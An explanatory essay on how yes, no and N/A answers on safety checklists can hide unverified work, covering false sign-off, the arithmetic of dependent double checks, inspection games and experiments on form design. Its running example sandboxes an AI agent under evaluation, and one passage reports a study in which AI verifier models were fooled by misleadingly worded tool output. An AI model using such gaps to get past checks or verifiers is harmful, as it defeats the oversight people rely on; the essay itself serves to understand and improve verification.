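# Ambiguous answers on safety checklists and the unverified work they can hide

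## What a yes, no or not-applicable answer can mean

A safety checklist is a written list of steps or conditions that someone must confirm before work goes on, such as before an aircraft takes off, a surgeon operates, a plant restarts or a company releases software. Its first purpose is to reduce reliance on memory. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, says flight crews can skip steps when they are distracted, tired, overloaded or complacent, and recommends reading the steps from a document instead of recalling them. People who were not present also rely on the completed checklist as a record. But the same answer can follow a full test, a glance at a document or no check at all, and the completed form looks the same in each case.

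A checklist's answer set is the list of answers it allows, commonly yes, no and not applicable (N/A). To sign off a step is to record, by name, that it is complete or approved. A sign-off is one kind of attestation, which is any signed or recorded statement that something is true, or that somebody did something, that others rely on without redoing the work. Change control, the procedure by which an organisation proposes, checks, approves and records a change to a product, plant or program, depends heavily on attestations. For example, an engineer who wants to alter a pump or a server fills in a form, reviewers answer their items, and a manager signs before the change goes ahead. An audit trail, by contrast, is a time-stamped record of who did what, such as a server log with an entry for every connection. It builds up as the work happens, and nobody can quietly alter it afterwards.

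In an invented example, a team wants to run a program it does not yet trust, perhaps an AI agent under evaluation, on an isolated machine. The change-control form includes the item "The test environment has no internet access: yes / no / N/A". An engineer ticks "yes" and signs, and a manager who has never seen the machine approves the test.

### Yes

The engineer could have meant any of the following.

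- I tried to reach outside addresses from the test machine just now, and every attempt failed.
- I read the design document, and according to it the machine has no outside connection.
- The colleague who set the machine up told me so.
- Our test machines never have internet access, so this one won't either.
- I have dealt with this item. (There was a connection and I removed it, or I asked the network team to remove it, or I have simply reached this line and want to move on.)

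One signature on a real form can have several meanings. *Surgical checklists* describes a hospital where the second check before an operation covers the patient's identity, the documents that give the site and the procedure, and the mark on the body, which the senior surgeon adds if the ward has not already done so. The consultant or a senior member of the team then signs once. A later reader of the chart cannot tell from that signature whether the surgeon found the mark or drew it, and so cannot tell how well the ward's own check worked.

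The fourth meaning, "it is normally so", is familiar in cockpits. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a consultancy's research brief, quotes a NASA report on pilots who gave the proper response as soon as they heard the call, without verifying the item, particularly in busy phases such as the approach. The habit is hard to notice because the answer is presumably true on most flights.

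A tick can mean "dealt with". ABS Group's *Inadequate Checklist*, an entry in a handbook for finding the root causes of industrial accidents, describes an operator whose procedure required a tick after each step. He instead ticked every step at the end of the procedure, although he had missed one. His ticks meant that he thought he had finished.

An answer can be a state claim, that something is so ("the valve is closed"), or an act claim, that somebody did a particular check ("I looked at the valve and it was closed"). The internet item is worded as a state claim, so a "yes" describes the machine and leaves open how the engineer knows. The manager will probably also take it as an act claim, since the form was meant to get somebody to check.

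The state claim can be true when the act claim is false, and vice versa. The machine may be isolated although nobody checked. Or the engineer may have tested it properly on Monday, and a colleague may have opened the firewall on Tuesday, a day before the run. Many checklists mix the two kinds of claim without marking which is which. *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room* reproduces the checklist used at the University of Gondar Hospital in Ethiopia, which has "Is the site marked?", a state claim, next to an item on whether the anaesthesia equipment and medication checks are complete, an act claim that leaves open who made the checks and when.

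### No, N/A and the blank box

A "no" on the internet item can mean at least three things. The first is that nobody has isolated the machine yet, or nobody has checked. The second is that somebody checked and found a working connection. The third is that the engineer meant "no, it has no internet access", which is the safe answer. Negative wording in an item makes this mistake more likely. The manager should wait in the first case, stop the test in the second and proceed in the third.

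N/A is worse, because people use it for whatever does not fit the other two boxes. On this item it could mean:

- the item does not apply, because the test is a discussion exercise with no machine in it;
- the information is missing, because the cloud provider has not disclosed its network settings;
- nobody tested it, because time ran out;
- a manager has waived the requirement for this run;
- another item covers it, perhaps on the network team's own form.

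Only the first is the literal meaning of "not applicable." The other four mean that the question is still open, that something was left out, that someone decided to accept a risk, or that the answer is said to be somewhere else. A reader who takes N/A literally will treat all five as closed.

A blank box is even less informative, because the person may have overlooked the item, done the check without ticking it, been unable to answer, or thought the item did not apply. On a form with a single tick box per item, leaving the box empty may also be the only way to record "no". The Gondar researchers collected checklists from 112 operations in early 2013 and counted 1,016 of 2,800 items (36.3%) as missed. They counted the question about a known allergy as missed 69 times. That count could combine cases in which nobody asked the patient, which is dangerous, with cases in which a nurse asked, heard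 "no" and saw nothing to tick.

### Ambiguity written into the rules

A checklist's own rules sometimes make its answers ambiguous. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine-learning research, requires authors to attach a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact, and rejects papers without one before review. In the template for its current edition, NeurIPS (2026) defines N/A as meaning either that the question is "Not Applicable" to the paper or that the relevant information is "Not Available". The conference's guidelines page for authors had the same definition on 13 April 2026. The guidelines that NeurIPS (2022) published for an earlier edition offered "n/a" as an answer without defining it. The later definition officially allows both readings, so a reader still cannot tell from the answer alone which one is meant.

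The definition of N/A also overlaps with "no". The template's example of an acceptable "no" is a case where authors could not find the licence for a dataset they used. Since that information is not available, the rules would equally allow them to answer N/A. Some questions also give N/A a more specific meaning. For the question on limitations, N/A means that the paper has none, which is a strong claim and a doubtful one for almost any paper. For the question on whether the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's claims, N/A means that they leave those claims out, and the template warns that reviewers will not take this well. For the question on proofs, N/A means only that the paper has no theoretical results.

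The template also has authors justify every answer, including N/A, in a sentence or two, and a good justification removes the ambiguity. The guidelines page, however, made the justification optional. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook describes the checklist as an aid to authors' reflection, and a vague answer does little harm to that purpose. But reviewers also use the answers as one factor in judging a paper, and the conference publishes them with the paper, so they also serve as attestations. ACL, a language-processing conference, gave "Not applicable" a single meaning. In its 2021 *Reproducibility FAQs*, it told authors to choose that answer for items not relevant to the submission, such as code in a paper that only presents a dataset.

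Database theory distinguished two kinds of missing value decades ago. Edgar F. Codd devised the relational model, which organizes a database into tables and which most commercial databases follow. Databases had commonly filled every gap in a table with the same mark, a "null". *The Relational Model for Database Management* (Codd, 1990) replaced the null with two marks. An A-mark stands for a value that is missing but applicable, such as a part's price that nobody has entered yet. An I-mark stands for a value that is missing and inapplicable, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse.

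The difference has practical consequences for checklists too. Codd observes that users eventually fill in most A-marked values as late data arrives, so an A-mark shows that somebody should still supply the value. An I-mark needs no follow-up unless the facts change. Software can also sometimes work out an I-mark from other data. For example, if the job column shows that an employee does not sell anything, the sales commission is inapplicable. In the same way, a reviewer could test an engineer's "does not apply" against the line of the form that describes the test set-up, whereas "I couldn't find out" gives the reviewer nothing to test and calls for more work.

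Codd also defined how the marks behave in arithmetic. A known number plus an A-marked one gives an A-marked result, so one missing price makes the total missing too, and the gap stays visible. A signature on a checklist doesn't preserve gaps this way, since a form with twenty-five answers of "yes" and one N/A that meant "not tested" can still be signed. Codd thought this part of his model was less securely founded than the rest, and critics proposed going back to an ordinary value that stands for "missing". A checklist needs only his classification, not the disputed logic built on it.

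### Which answer is the safe one

On every checklist item, one answer is reassuring and the other should stop the work. For "The test environment has no internet access", the reassuring answer is "yes". If the item said "The test environment has internet access" instead, the reassuring answer would be "no". Mixing the two kinds of item on one form can lead to mistakes. The ABS Group handbook describes a checklist on which "yes" was the desirable answer to 23 of 26 questions. People often answered the other three wrongly, and an operator failed to open a valve. The entry is a few lines long and gives no plant name or error rates, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Still, it is easy to see how people would keep ticking "yes" after a run of items where "yes" means all is well.

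In the first phase of the Gondar checklist, "no" is the reassuring answer to three of the eight items: known allergy, difficult airway, and risk of heavy blood loss. The researchers counted these three as missed 158 times out of a possible 336 (47%), compared with 115 out of 560 (21%) for the other five. Staff may have left the box empty when the answer was "no", but other explanations are possible, and the counts aren't enough to tell which is right. The item on marking the site, where "yes" is the reassuring answer, was also among the worst, with 61 misses. Perhaps some of those operations had no side to mark, so a blank may have meant "not applicable".

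Wording every item so that "yes" means safe removes the few items where "yes" means unsafe, but it also lets a signer tick "yes" down the whole column without reading. Answer choices that make signers record what they saw avoid much of this trade-off.

### Three causes of a misleading record

When someone answers "yes" to confirm that a machine is offline and it turns out to be online, the wording may have been unclear, or the person may have taken a shortcut in good faith or lied.

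The wording of a result can lead a reader to approve something false even when nobody in the chain has lied or skimped. *Who Verifies the Tools* (2026) tested this on AI systems. A software tool returned a result, a piece of code put the result into words, and a second AI model, the verifier, judged whether an answer based on it was acceptable. The false answer stayed the same, and only the wording of the tool's output varied. When the wording was misleading about the result's scope, completeness or uncertainty, verifiers accepted the false answer 30 times out of 30, compared with 0 out of 30 when the wording was clear. When it was misleading about the result's origin, clear wording helped little, reducing acceptances from 18 to 14 out of 30. These numbers don't transfer to forms that people fill in, because the readers were models and the wording came from a tool's report, not a checklist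 item.

An honest shortcut is an answer that someone believes but has not checked. Surgical staff interviewed for *Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* called this habit "tick-n-flick", meaning that team members go through the motions without listening to the information or thinking about it. The engineer who ticks "yes" because test machines are always isolated is doing the same.

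Falsification is giving an answer one knows to be untrue. False sign-off, which auditing researchers also call premature sign-off, is a wider term for signing for a required step that nobody carried out, whatever the signer believed. If the procedure requires a connection test and the engineer signs out of habit without doing the test, that is a false sign-off even if the machine is isolated. It is also falsification if the engineer knew that the signature meant the test had been done.

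Three engineers might tick "yes" on the same item for different reasons. One took "internet access" to mean incoming connections only, and tested for those. Another ticked it out of habit. The third knew that nobody had run the test but did not want to delay the launch. Each form would show a tick, a name and a date, but not what the engineer understood or knew. The record occasionally shows a problem, as when a signature is timed earlier than the work it covers, but ABS Group warns that staff can easily fill in a checklist before or after the task, and many forms don't record times.

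Evidence of whether a check was really done usually comes from outside the form. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed in 1988 after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. The crew had made the proper checklist callouts. PRISM quotes the investigators as observing that less than one second passed between challenge and response, too little time to do what the responses required. A ticked box would have shown only that the crew gave the right answers.

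## How much a tick tells the person who reads it

A manager who reads "yes" on a form wants to know how likely it is that something is still wrong. That depends on how common defects are and how often the work behind the tick would have missed one. The calculations below use invented, round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

Suppose 5% of items are defective, meaning that one test machine in twenty still has an internet connection it shouldn't have, and no check raises a false alarm, so every sound item gets a "yes". Suppose also that a full test, in which the engineer tries to reach outside addresses, misses 10% of defects, while a paper review misses 70% because a design document describes the machine as planned. Ticking without checking misses every defect.

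### One tick

Bayes' rule turns a miss rate into the figure the manager needs. Write d for the share of defective items and m for the miss rate. A defective item gets a "yes" with probability m and a sound item always gets one, so:

P(defect, given "yes") = (d × m) / (d × m + 1 − d)

For the full test this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5%. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 items, of which 50 are defective and 950 are sound.

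| Work behind the "yes" | Defects missed, of 50 | "Yes" answers, of 1,000 | Chance of a defect after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |
| Paper review | 35 | 985 | 3.6% |
| No check | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |

Before anyone fills in the form, the odds of a defect are 1 to 19. A "yes" multiplies those odds by the miss rate, so a full test that misses one defect in ten lowers them to 1 to 190. A tick entered without a check has a miss rate of one, so the odds stay at 1 to 19 and the manager learns nothing about whether there is a defect.

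The manager can't see which kind of tick is on the form. Suppose 20% of ticks rest on tests, 30% on paper reviews and 50% on nothing. The chance of a defect behind a tick is then the weighted average:

0.2 × 0.52% + 0.3 × 3.55% + 0.5 × 5% = 3.7%

A manager who assumes that every tick rests on a test would put the chance that a ticked item is defective at 0.5%, which is too low by a factor of seven. The average miss rate in this mixture is 73%, slightly worse than if somebody had only read the documents for every item. The factor of seven hardly depends on the assumption that 5% of items have defects. If 0.5% did, the manager's estimate and the true figure would both fall about tenfold, so the ratio between them would stay about the same.

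### A whole form

If a checklist has 20 independent items, all ticked, the chance that none of them hides a defect is 0.963 to the 20th power, or 47%, so the chance of at least one hidden defect is about 53%. If every tick were based on a test, that chance would be about 10%.

The ticks on a form are unlikely to be independent, since an engineer in a hurry probably treats every item the same way. Suppose instead that 20% of forms are based entirely on tests, 30% entirely on paper reviews and 50% on no checks at all. The chance of at least one hidden defect is then 10% on a tested form, 51% on a reviewed one and 64% on an unchecked one. The average, 50%, is close to the earlier figure, but the three kinds of form look the same to the manager.

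A single error can also make several ticks wrong. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) describe a technician who calibrates three instrument set points with the same test equipment. They put the chance of setting up the equipment wrongly at 1 in 100. If that happens, the first set point seems to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it. When the second seems to need it too, he becomes suspicious nine times in ten and rechecks his equipment. Otherwise, he adjusts the third as well. All three end up wrong about once in 1,000 jobs, whereas three independent errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance, would occur together once in a million. Three ticks for "set point calibrated" would look like three pieces of evidence, even though they all depend on one set-up.

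An engineer who never checks never writes "no", a pattern that a manager can see only by keeping old forms. At a 5% defect rate, an engineer who really tests would give 200 straight "yes" answers about once in 10,000 tries, while one who only reads documents would do so about once in 20. But this inference depends heavily on the defect rate. If only 0.5% of items are defective, an engineer who really tests has a 41% chance of a clean run of 200, so a clean record is no reason for suspicion.

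### Why a second signature may add little

Organisations often respond to doubtful ticks by asking for another signature. If two people each miss 10% of defects and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of defects get past both, and the chance that a ticked item is defective drops from 0.5% with one tick to 0.05% with two. Swain and Guttmann considered it very unusual for a checker's errors to be unrelated to those of the person checked.

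Their handbook sets out THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a method for estimating how human error contributes to accidents in nuclear plants. THERP has five levels of dependence between one action and the next, each with its own formula. In the formulas, k is the chance that the second person would miss the defect when working alone, and the result is the chance of missing it given that the first person already has. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) prints all five formulas. For k = 0.1, their results match the handbook's table of worked values after rounding.

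| Dependence | Second person's miss rate, after a first miss | For k = 0.1 | Both miss | Chance of a defect after two "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.08% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.12% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.29% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.52% |

Every row has the same form, a + (1 − a) × k. One can read a as the chance that the second person simply repeats the first person's mistake, and it takes the values 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. An independent second signature would cut the risk tenfold, but at high dependence (a = 1/2) it doesn't quite halve the risk, and at complete dependence (a = 1) it does nothing. It also does nothing at any level of dependence if the second person doesn't check, as with the manager who has never seen the test machine, because k is then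 1 and all five formulas give 1.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Somebody who adds a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a slip, so they rate the dependence between the two additions as high. Adding upwards the second time reduces it to low, though a badly written 3 may still be misread as an 8. Waiting a day makes the second addition practically independent of the first. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction on the tax form, because the reader will probably misread it the same way again, so they rate that dependence as high or complete. On a checklist, two engineers who take "internet access" to mean incoming connections will both test carefully and tick "yes" without checking outgoing connections.

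Under their other guidelines, dependence also rises when two actions are close in time and place, and when the people involved have similar training, status and responsibilities. A colleague called over to countersign usually meets all of these conditions. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a nurse pulled away from her own work to confirm a drug, on the same shift and under the same workload as the nurse who had picked the wrong vial. In hospital observations cited by Human Reliability (2024), double checks were truly independent in about 1% of cases.

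A second signature could even increase the number of missed defects. Suppose the engineer tests less carefully because somebody else will check, and misses 30% of defects instead of 10%. If dependence between the two checks is high, 16.5% of defects get past both people, compared with 10% for one careful engineer working alone.

Swain and Guttmann called the THERP values interim, chosen to give believable answers, and their chapter deals mainly with successive tasks by one person. Yang and Park note that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor, and got estimates from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two students who failed both actions, so the spread may be mostly noise. The formulas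 are still useful for seeing how quickly the benefit of a second check shrinks, but a manager can't use them to work out what a particular second signature is worth.

Repeated checks over time raise the same problem. In one of the handbook's examples, a valve in an emergency cooling system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying in the wrong position after a quarterly test. Two monthly checks, each missing the error 5% of the time, shorten how long it would go unnoticed, and the chance that the cooling water is unavailable falls to about 4 in 10,000. If staff tick the monthly checks without looking at the valve, that chance goes back to 1 in 1,000, but the plant's risk estimate would still use the lower figure.

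### How N/A inflates a score

Organisations also add up answers into a completion or compliance score, which N/A answers affect. In another invented example, a 100-item form has 60 "yes", 10 "no" and 30 N/A answers. Organisations usually leave out the N/As, which gives a score of 60 / 70, or 86%.

Leaving the 30 items out of the denominator is fair if none of them apply. If 20 of them were work that nobody did, they belong in the denominator, and the score is 60 / 90, or 67%. If all 30 were undone work, the score is 60%. In Codd's terms, the A-marks (missing but applicable) should stay in the denominator and only the I-marks (inapplicable) should drop out. If the form doesn't separate them, the score should be reported as a range from 60% to 86%.

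A team can also raise its score under this rule by relabelling undone items. If it records them correctly, with 60 "yes", 30 "no" and 10 N/A, it scores 67%. It could reach 86% by doing 17 of the 30 missing items, or by changing 20 of the "no" answers to N/A, which takes about a minute. Changing all 30 would bring the score to 100%.

### What it costs to answer falsely

A false "yes" saves the signer the time the test would have taken, and usually nobody asks about it that day. A "no" stops the work and brings questions, and the person who wrote it may have to fix the problem. False alarms, left out so far, make this worse. If a test wrongly flags 10% of sound items, about two thirds of all "no" answers concern an item with nothing wrong, and colleagues will come to see them as a nuisance. A "yes" after such a test is almost as reliable as before, with a 0.6% chance of a defect.

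The obvious remedy is to inspect some of the answers, and game theorists have studied how much inspection it takes. Von Stengel (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting obligations they have an incentive to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, lists applications in auditing and accounting, as well as in arms control, where the theory began.

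A simple example with invented numbers shows why some false answers persist. A test takes the engineer one hour. An engineer who skips it and ticks "yes" loses the equivalent of 20 hours if an auditor finds out. An inspection takes the auditor two hours and always reveals a skipped test. If nobody discovers a skipped test, the organisation loses 40 hours on average.

Engineers skip the test if the auditor never inspects. If the auditor always inspects, engineers always test, so the inspections find nothing and the auditor is tempted to stop. The only stable outcome is for the auditor to inspect some items and engineers to skip some tests. The auditor inspects 5% of items, so an engineer who skips a test expects to lose one hour (5% of 20 hours), which equals the hour saved. Engineers skip 5% of tests, so an auditor who doesn't inspect an item expects to lose two hours (5% of 40 hours), which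 equals the time an inspection takes.

Doubling the penalty in this game doesn't reduce the number of false ticks. The auditor responds by inspecting half as often, and engineers still skip 5% of tests, because that rate depends on the auditor's incentives. Shorter inspections do reduce it, and engineers skip 2.5% of tests if each inspection takes one hour.

The auditor does much better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. At a 6% rate, an engineer who skips a test saves one hour but loses 1.2 on average, so skipping is never worthwhile. The auditor then spends 0.12 hours per item, whereas the organisation loses two hours per item at the stable mixture. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. It depends on the auditor continuing inspections that find nothing, which are hard to justify in a budget.

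Many auditors can't inspect as often as they would need to. In Dresher's classic game, which von Stengel generalises, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. If our auditor can inspect only 2% of items, the engineer's average penalty for skipping a test is 0.4 hours, so it is worth running only the tests that take less than 24 minutes. Rare inspection would therefore leave false answers mainly on the most laborious items, which may well be the ones that matter most.

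All of this holds only if an inspection reveals a skipped test, and it often may not. An auditor who only rereads the form will find a "yes" and a signature. An auditor who re-tests the machine checks the state claim (the machine is isolated), and 95% of machines are isolated whether or not the engineer tested them. Even if the auditor re-tested every machine, missing the usual 10% of defects, an engineer who skipped the test would be penalized on only 4.5% of items. The expected loss would be 0.9 hours, less than the one hour saved, so the engineer would still gain by skipping. To deter skipping, the auditor needs evidence about the act claim (the engineer tested the machine), such as a log of the connection attempts. Incentives can also change in other ways, as in a field trial with auditors in Gujarat, India.

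### Where the model is too simple

Engineers don't skip checks at random. Someone who knows the machines may skip the items that are almost certainly fine. If the unchecked half of the items has a defect rate of 1% and the checked half 9%, the chance that a ticked item is defective falls from 3.7% to 2.6%. If engineers instead skip the awkward items, and those have the 9% rate, the chance rises to 4.7%. The general picture is the same in both cases, but a manager who wants an exact figure would need to know why engineers skip checks.

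The game also models signers as weighing hours against penalties. Plenty of engineers test because it is their job, even when nobody would find out if they didn't, and others skip tests out of habit. A higher penalty would presumably do little to change a habit the signer hardly notices. THERP has the opposite bias. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the companion guide to the handbook, assume that staff act in what they believe to be the plant's best interests, and exclude sabotage and other malevolent acts. This covers an engineer who thinks a test is unnecessary, but not one who knows the test matters and signs anyway to get home on time, so THERP's estimates will tend to be too low wherever false sign-off is common.

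A single number for dependence is also crude. In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model for analysing how the failure of a first action changes the context of later ones, and which kinds of mental error become more likely as a result. The equivalent for a checklist would be to ask what the second signer saw before answering. A signer who sees a column of ticks and a colleague's name answers in a different context from one who gets a blank form.

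The mixture of tests, reviews and empty ticks affects the result most, and an organisation can estimate it without asking anyone to admit to an empty tick. It can pick 200 ticked items at random and test them again. If the re-test misses nothing, it would find about seven defects under the invented mixture, and about one if every tick rested on a full test.

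## Experiments on answer formats, signatures and auditors

Organisations that distrust the ticks on their forms often redesign the form by requiring an explicit answer to every item, adding an honesty statement or making the checklist compulsory. Others change who pays the signer and who re-checks the work. Researchers have tested versions of all these changes in randomised experiments, but the participants were students, paid volunteers, biologists and pollution auditors, and none was filling in a safety checklist. How far each result applies to safety checklists depends largely on what the participants stood to gain or lose by answering falsely.

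### An explicit answer for every item

Survey researchers call a form with one box per item, like the Gondar surgical checklist, "check-all-that-apply". A forced-choice form instead has a "yes" and a "no" for each item.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, asked randomly chosen groups of students at Washington State University the same questions in either a check-all or a forced-choice format. The questions covered topics such as which campus services the students had used, which sports they followed and how the university should adjust its budget. A little over half of the students invited responded, completing 4,338 questionnaires across two web surveys and one paper survey.

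Each question listed between 9 and 15 options. Students marked an average of 4.1 options as applying on the check-all lists and 5.0 on the forced-choice lists. The forced-choice average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. On the web, students also took about two and a half times as long to complete the forced-choice lists. Clicking "no" accounts for some of the extra time, but probably not all of it.

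Many students seem to have stopped early on the check-all lists. Those who took longer than average marked 5.6 options and the rest marked 3.7, though students with more to report would naturally take longer. Stronger evidence comes from lists that the researchers also presented in reverse order. Options drew significantly more ticks in the first three positions than in the last three on eight of ten questions among the quicker students, but on only one among the slower students.

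Smyth and colleagues repeat an older argument that a blank can mean the option doesn't apply, the person is undecided, or the person overlooked it. They didn't ask the students which it was, but their averages allow a rough estimate of how many blanks hid a "yes". The lists had 12.5 options on average. A student on a check-all list left about 8.4 of them blank, and would have answered "yes" to about 0.9 of those under forced choice. If the forced-choice answers are right, roughly one blank in nine hid a "yes" and most of the others meant "no". That proportion wouldn't apply to an operating theatre, but it shows why a reader can't treat every blank as a "no".

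Forced choice doesn't remove all the ambiguity. When the researchers added "neutral" to the question about sports, it mostly replaced "no" answers, so some earlier "no" answers had come from students with no definite view. On a checklist, an undecided "no" is dangerous on items such as the allergy question, where "no" is the reassuring answer. A few students, 2.7% on average and up to 11.3% on one question, also ignored the "no" column and ticked only "yes".

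Later studies mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that forced choice gave similar results by telephone and on the web. *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, a review by the research consultancy MeasuringU, reports differences from 0.05% in one of the firm's own surveys to 24% in a 2015 experiment. That range is only a rough guide, because the review gives a difference of 0.8% for Smyth and colleagues, while their tables show a gap of about 7% of the options offered.

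None of these results shows that forced choice is more accurate. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that they had nothing to check the students' answers against. The students also lost nothing by answering "no", unlike an engineer whose "no" stops the work. The experiments support forced choice as a way to tell a "no" from a missed item, but they provide no evidence that it gets anyone to check the valve.

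### Signing at the top

Most forms put the signature at the end, after the signer has given any false answers. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that moving the signature to the beginning made people more honest. They reasoned that signing a declaration would bring ethics to mind before people had a chance to cheat.

The researchers described three experiments. In the first, 101 students did a puzzle task, reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form, and were paid according to what they reported. The researchers knew the true scores. Students who signed the form at the top claimed much less for the puzzles than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 1.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary). In a second experiment with 60 people, the difference was 0.53. The third used odometer readings from 13,488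 customers of a car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which the researchers took as greater honesty, presumably because drivers who report low mileage can pay less.

The paper became influential, and governments tried to apply it. Three researchers then failed to reproduce the effect in new experiments and invited all five original authors to join them. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) found no effect in any of six studies with 5,794 participants in total.

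In one study, 444 people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total, and higher totals earned more lottery tickets. Honest reports would average 13. People who signed first averaged 14.76 and the others 14.48, so both groups inflated their totals by about the same amount. In four studies with 4,115 participants, people reported how many word puzzles they had solved, including some with no solution so that researchers could spot impossible claims. The sixth study repeated the original mock tax form with 1,235 people. The difference in claimed puzzle scores was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 in the original. In the sixth study, 56% of the comparison group overclaimed, so there was plenty of cheating for a signature to reduce.

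Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance data. Before the experiment, cars in the sign-at-the-bottom group had averaged 75,035 miles on the previous form, and cars in the other group had averaged 59,693. Random assignment of more than 13,000 customers would practically never produce a gap that large. Kristal and colleagues thought the randomisation might have failed or never taken place.

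The bloggers behind Data Colada, who re-examine published research data, concluded in 2021 that the insurance data in Shu et al. were fabricated. A writer for the Society of Actuaries (2021) mentions signs that a random-number generator had produced the odometer readings. PNAS retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al*, 2021). In a later post, *Clusterfake*, the bloggers also challenged the data from the paper's first laboratory experiment.

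The evidence against moving the signature is now strong, at least for tasks like these. Kristal and colleagues expressly leave open whether an honesty statement works better than no statement. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, but one of them is the laboratory experiment whose data the bloggers dispute. Several other laboratory studies found less cheating when people made a pledge beforehand than when they made none. Results from real forms are mixed too. An extra signature prompt before a tax form in Guatemala did not increase tax collection, while a prompt on a form for vendors in the United States reportedly raised the median sales they declared.

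In all these experiments, people know the truth and can earn money by misstating it, so the results apply to falsification but not to honest shortcuts. An engineer who ticks "yes" out of habit could sign "correct to the best of my knowledge" in good faith, whether the signature is at the top or the bottom of the form. A declaration that names the act ("I tried to connect from this machine today") would be harder to sign out of habit, but none of these experiments tested one.

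### A compulsory checklist that nobody read

Scientific journals have tried to improve papers by making authors complete a checklist. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. Many journals endorsed the guidelines after 2010, with little visible improvement in the papers.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the IICARus trial, which tested a stronger measure at the journal PLOS ONE. Between March and June 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 1,689 submitted papers to normal handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. The journal told authors who received the request that their paper could not advance without the checklist, and asked them to give the page on which the paper dealt with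 each item. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know that a trial was under way.

Although the checklist was required, papers whose authors ignored a second request for it still went to review, and nobody compared any completed checklist with its paper. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 from normal handling and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors, working in pairs and without knowing which group a paper belonged to, scored each one against 108 detailed questions, which the researchers grouped into 38 items.

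No paper in either group met every item. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items under normal handling and 39.5% with the checklist request. The only statistically significant improvement was in details of animal care, such as food, light and temperature, which were complete in 74.1% of the checklist group's papers and 52.1% of the others. The request also lengthened a typical paper's time in the editorial office from six days to nine.

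The page number requested for each item is an example of an evidence pointer, a reference in an answer to the material that supports it. Completed forms were returned for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, and none of those papers reported everything in the guidelines. The number of false answers is unknown, because the researchers didn't compare the forms with the papers and some authors may have admitted the gaps. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a later survey of published papers, found only three with a checklist among those it examined from 2018. Some answers did not match the papers, and information on animal health and welfare was missing or marked "not relevant" when it did apply. Three forms are too few to estimate how often this happens.

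The IICARus trial could have missed small improvements in reporting. Hair and colleagues designed it to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50% on one item, and correcting for 38 comparisons made smaller changes harder to establish. Reporting of sample-size calculations rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. The share of papers reporting whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%, although this came from an extra analysis without a significance test. Reporting of blinded assessment, where the person measuring the outcome doesn't know which treatment an animal received, stayed at about 19%. Assessors also agreed poorly on some questions, which would make any real difference harder to detect.

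Authors may have improved the animal-care details because they already had them and lost nothing by adding them. Admitting that nobody blinded the assessment is more awkward. If so, a checklist that nobody reads will mostly collect information that is easy to give, while a safety manager usually worries more about information that is harder to disclose.

Stricter handling of checklists may work better. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten Nature journals that required a different checklist at first revision. Reporting in those journals improved more than in comparable journals, but the research was not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that reporting improves when somebody assesses compliance during peer review. Such checks take reviewers' time, and in 2024 NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that gave authors feedback on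 their checklist answers.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the readings

The largest improvement in these experiments came from changing the auditors' working conditions. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who filed false reports could in principle lose their certificates, but the state regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them.

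Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. The price difference alone suggested that auditors were skipping work, and some were presumably filling in readings they had never taken.

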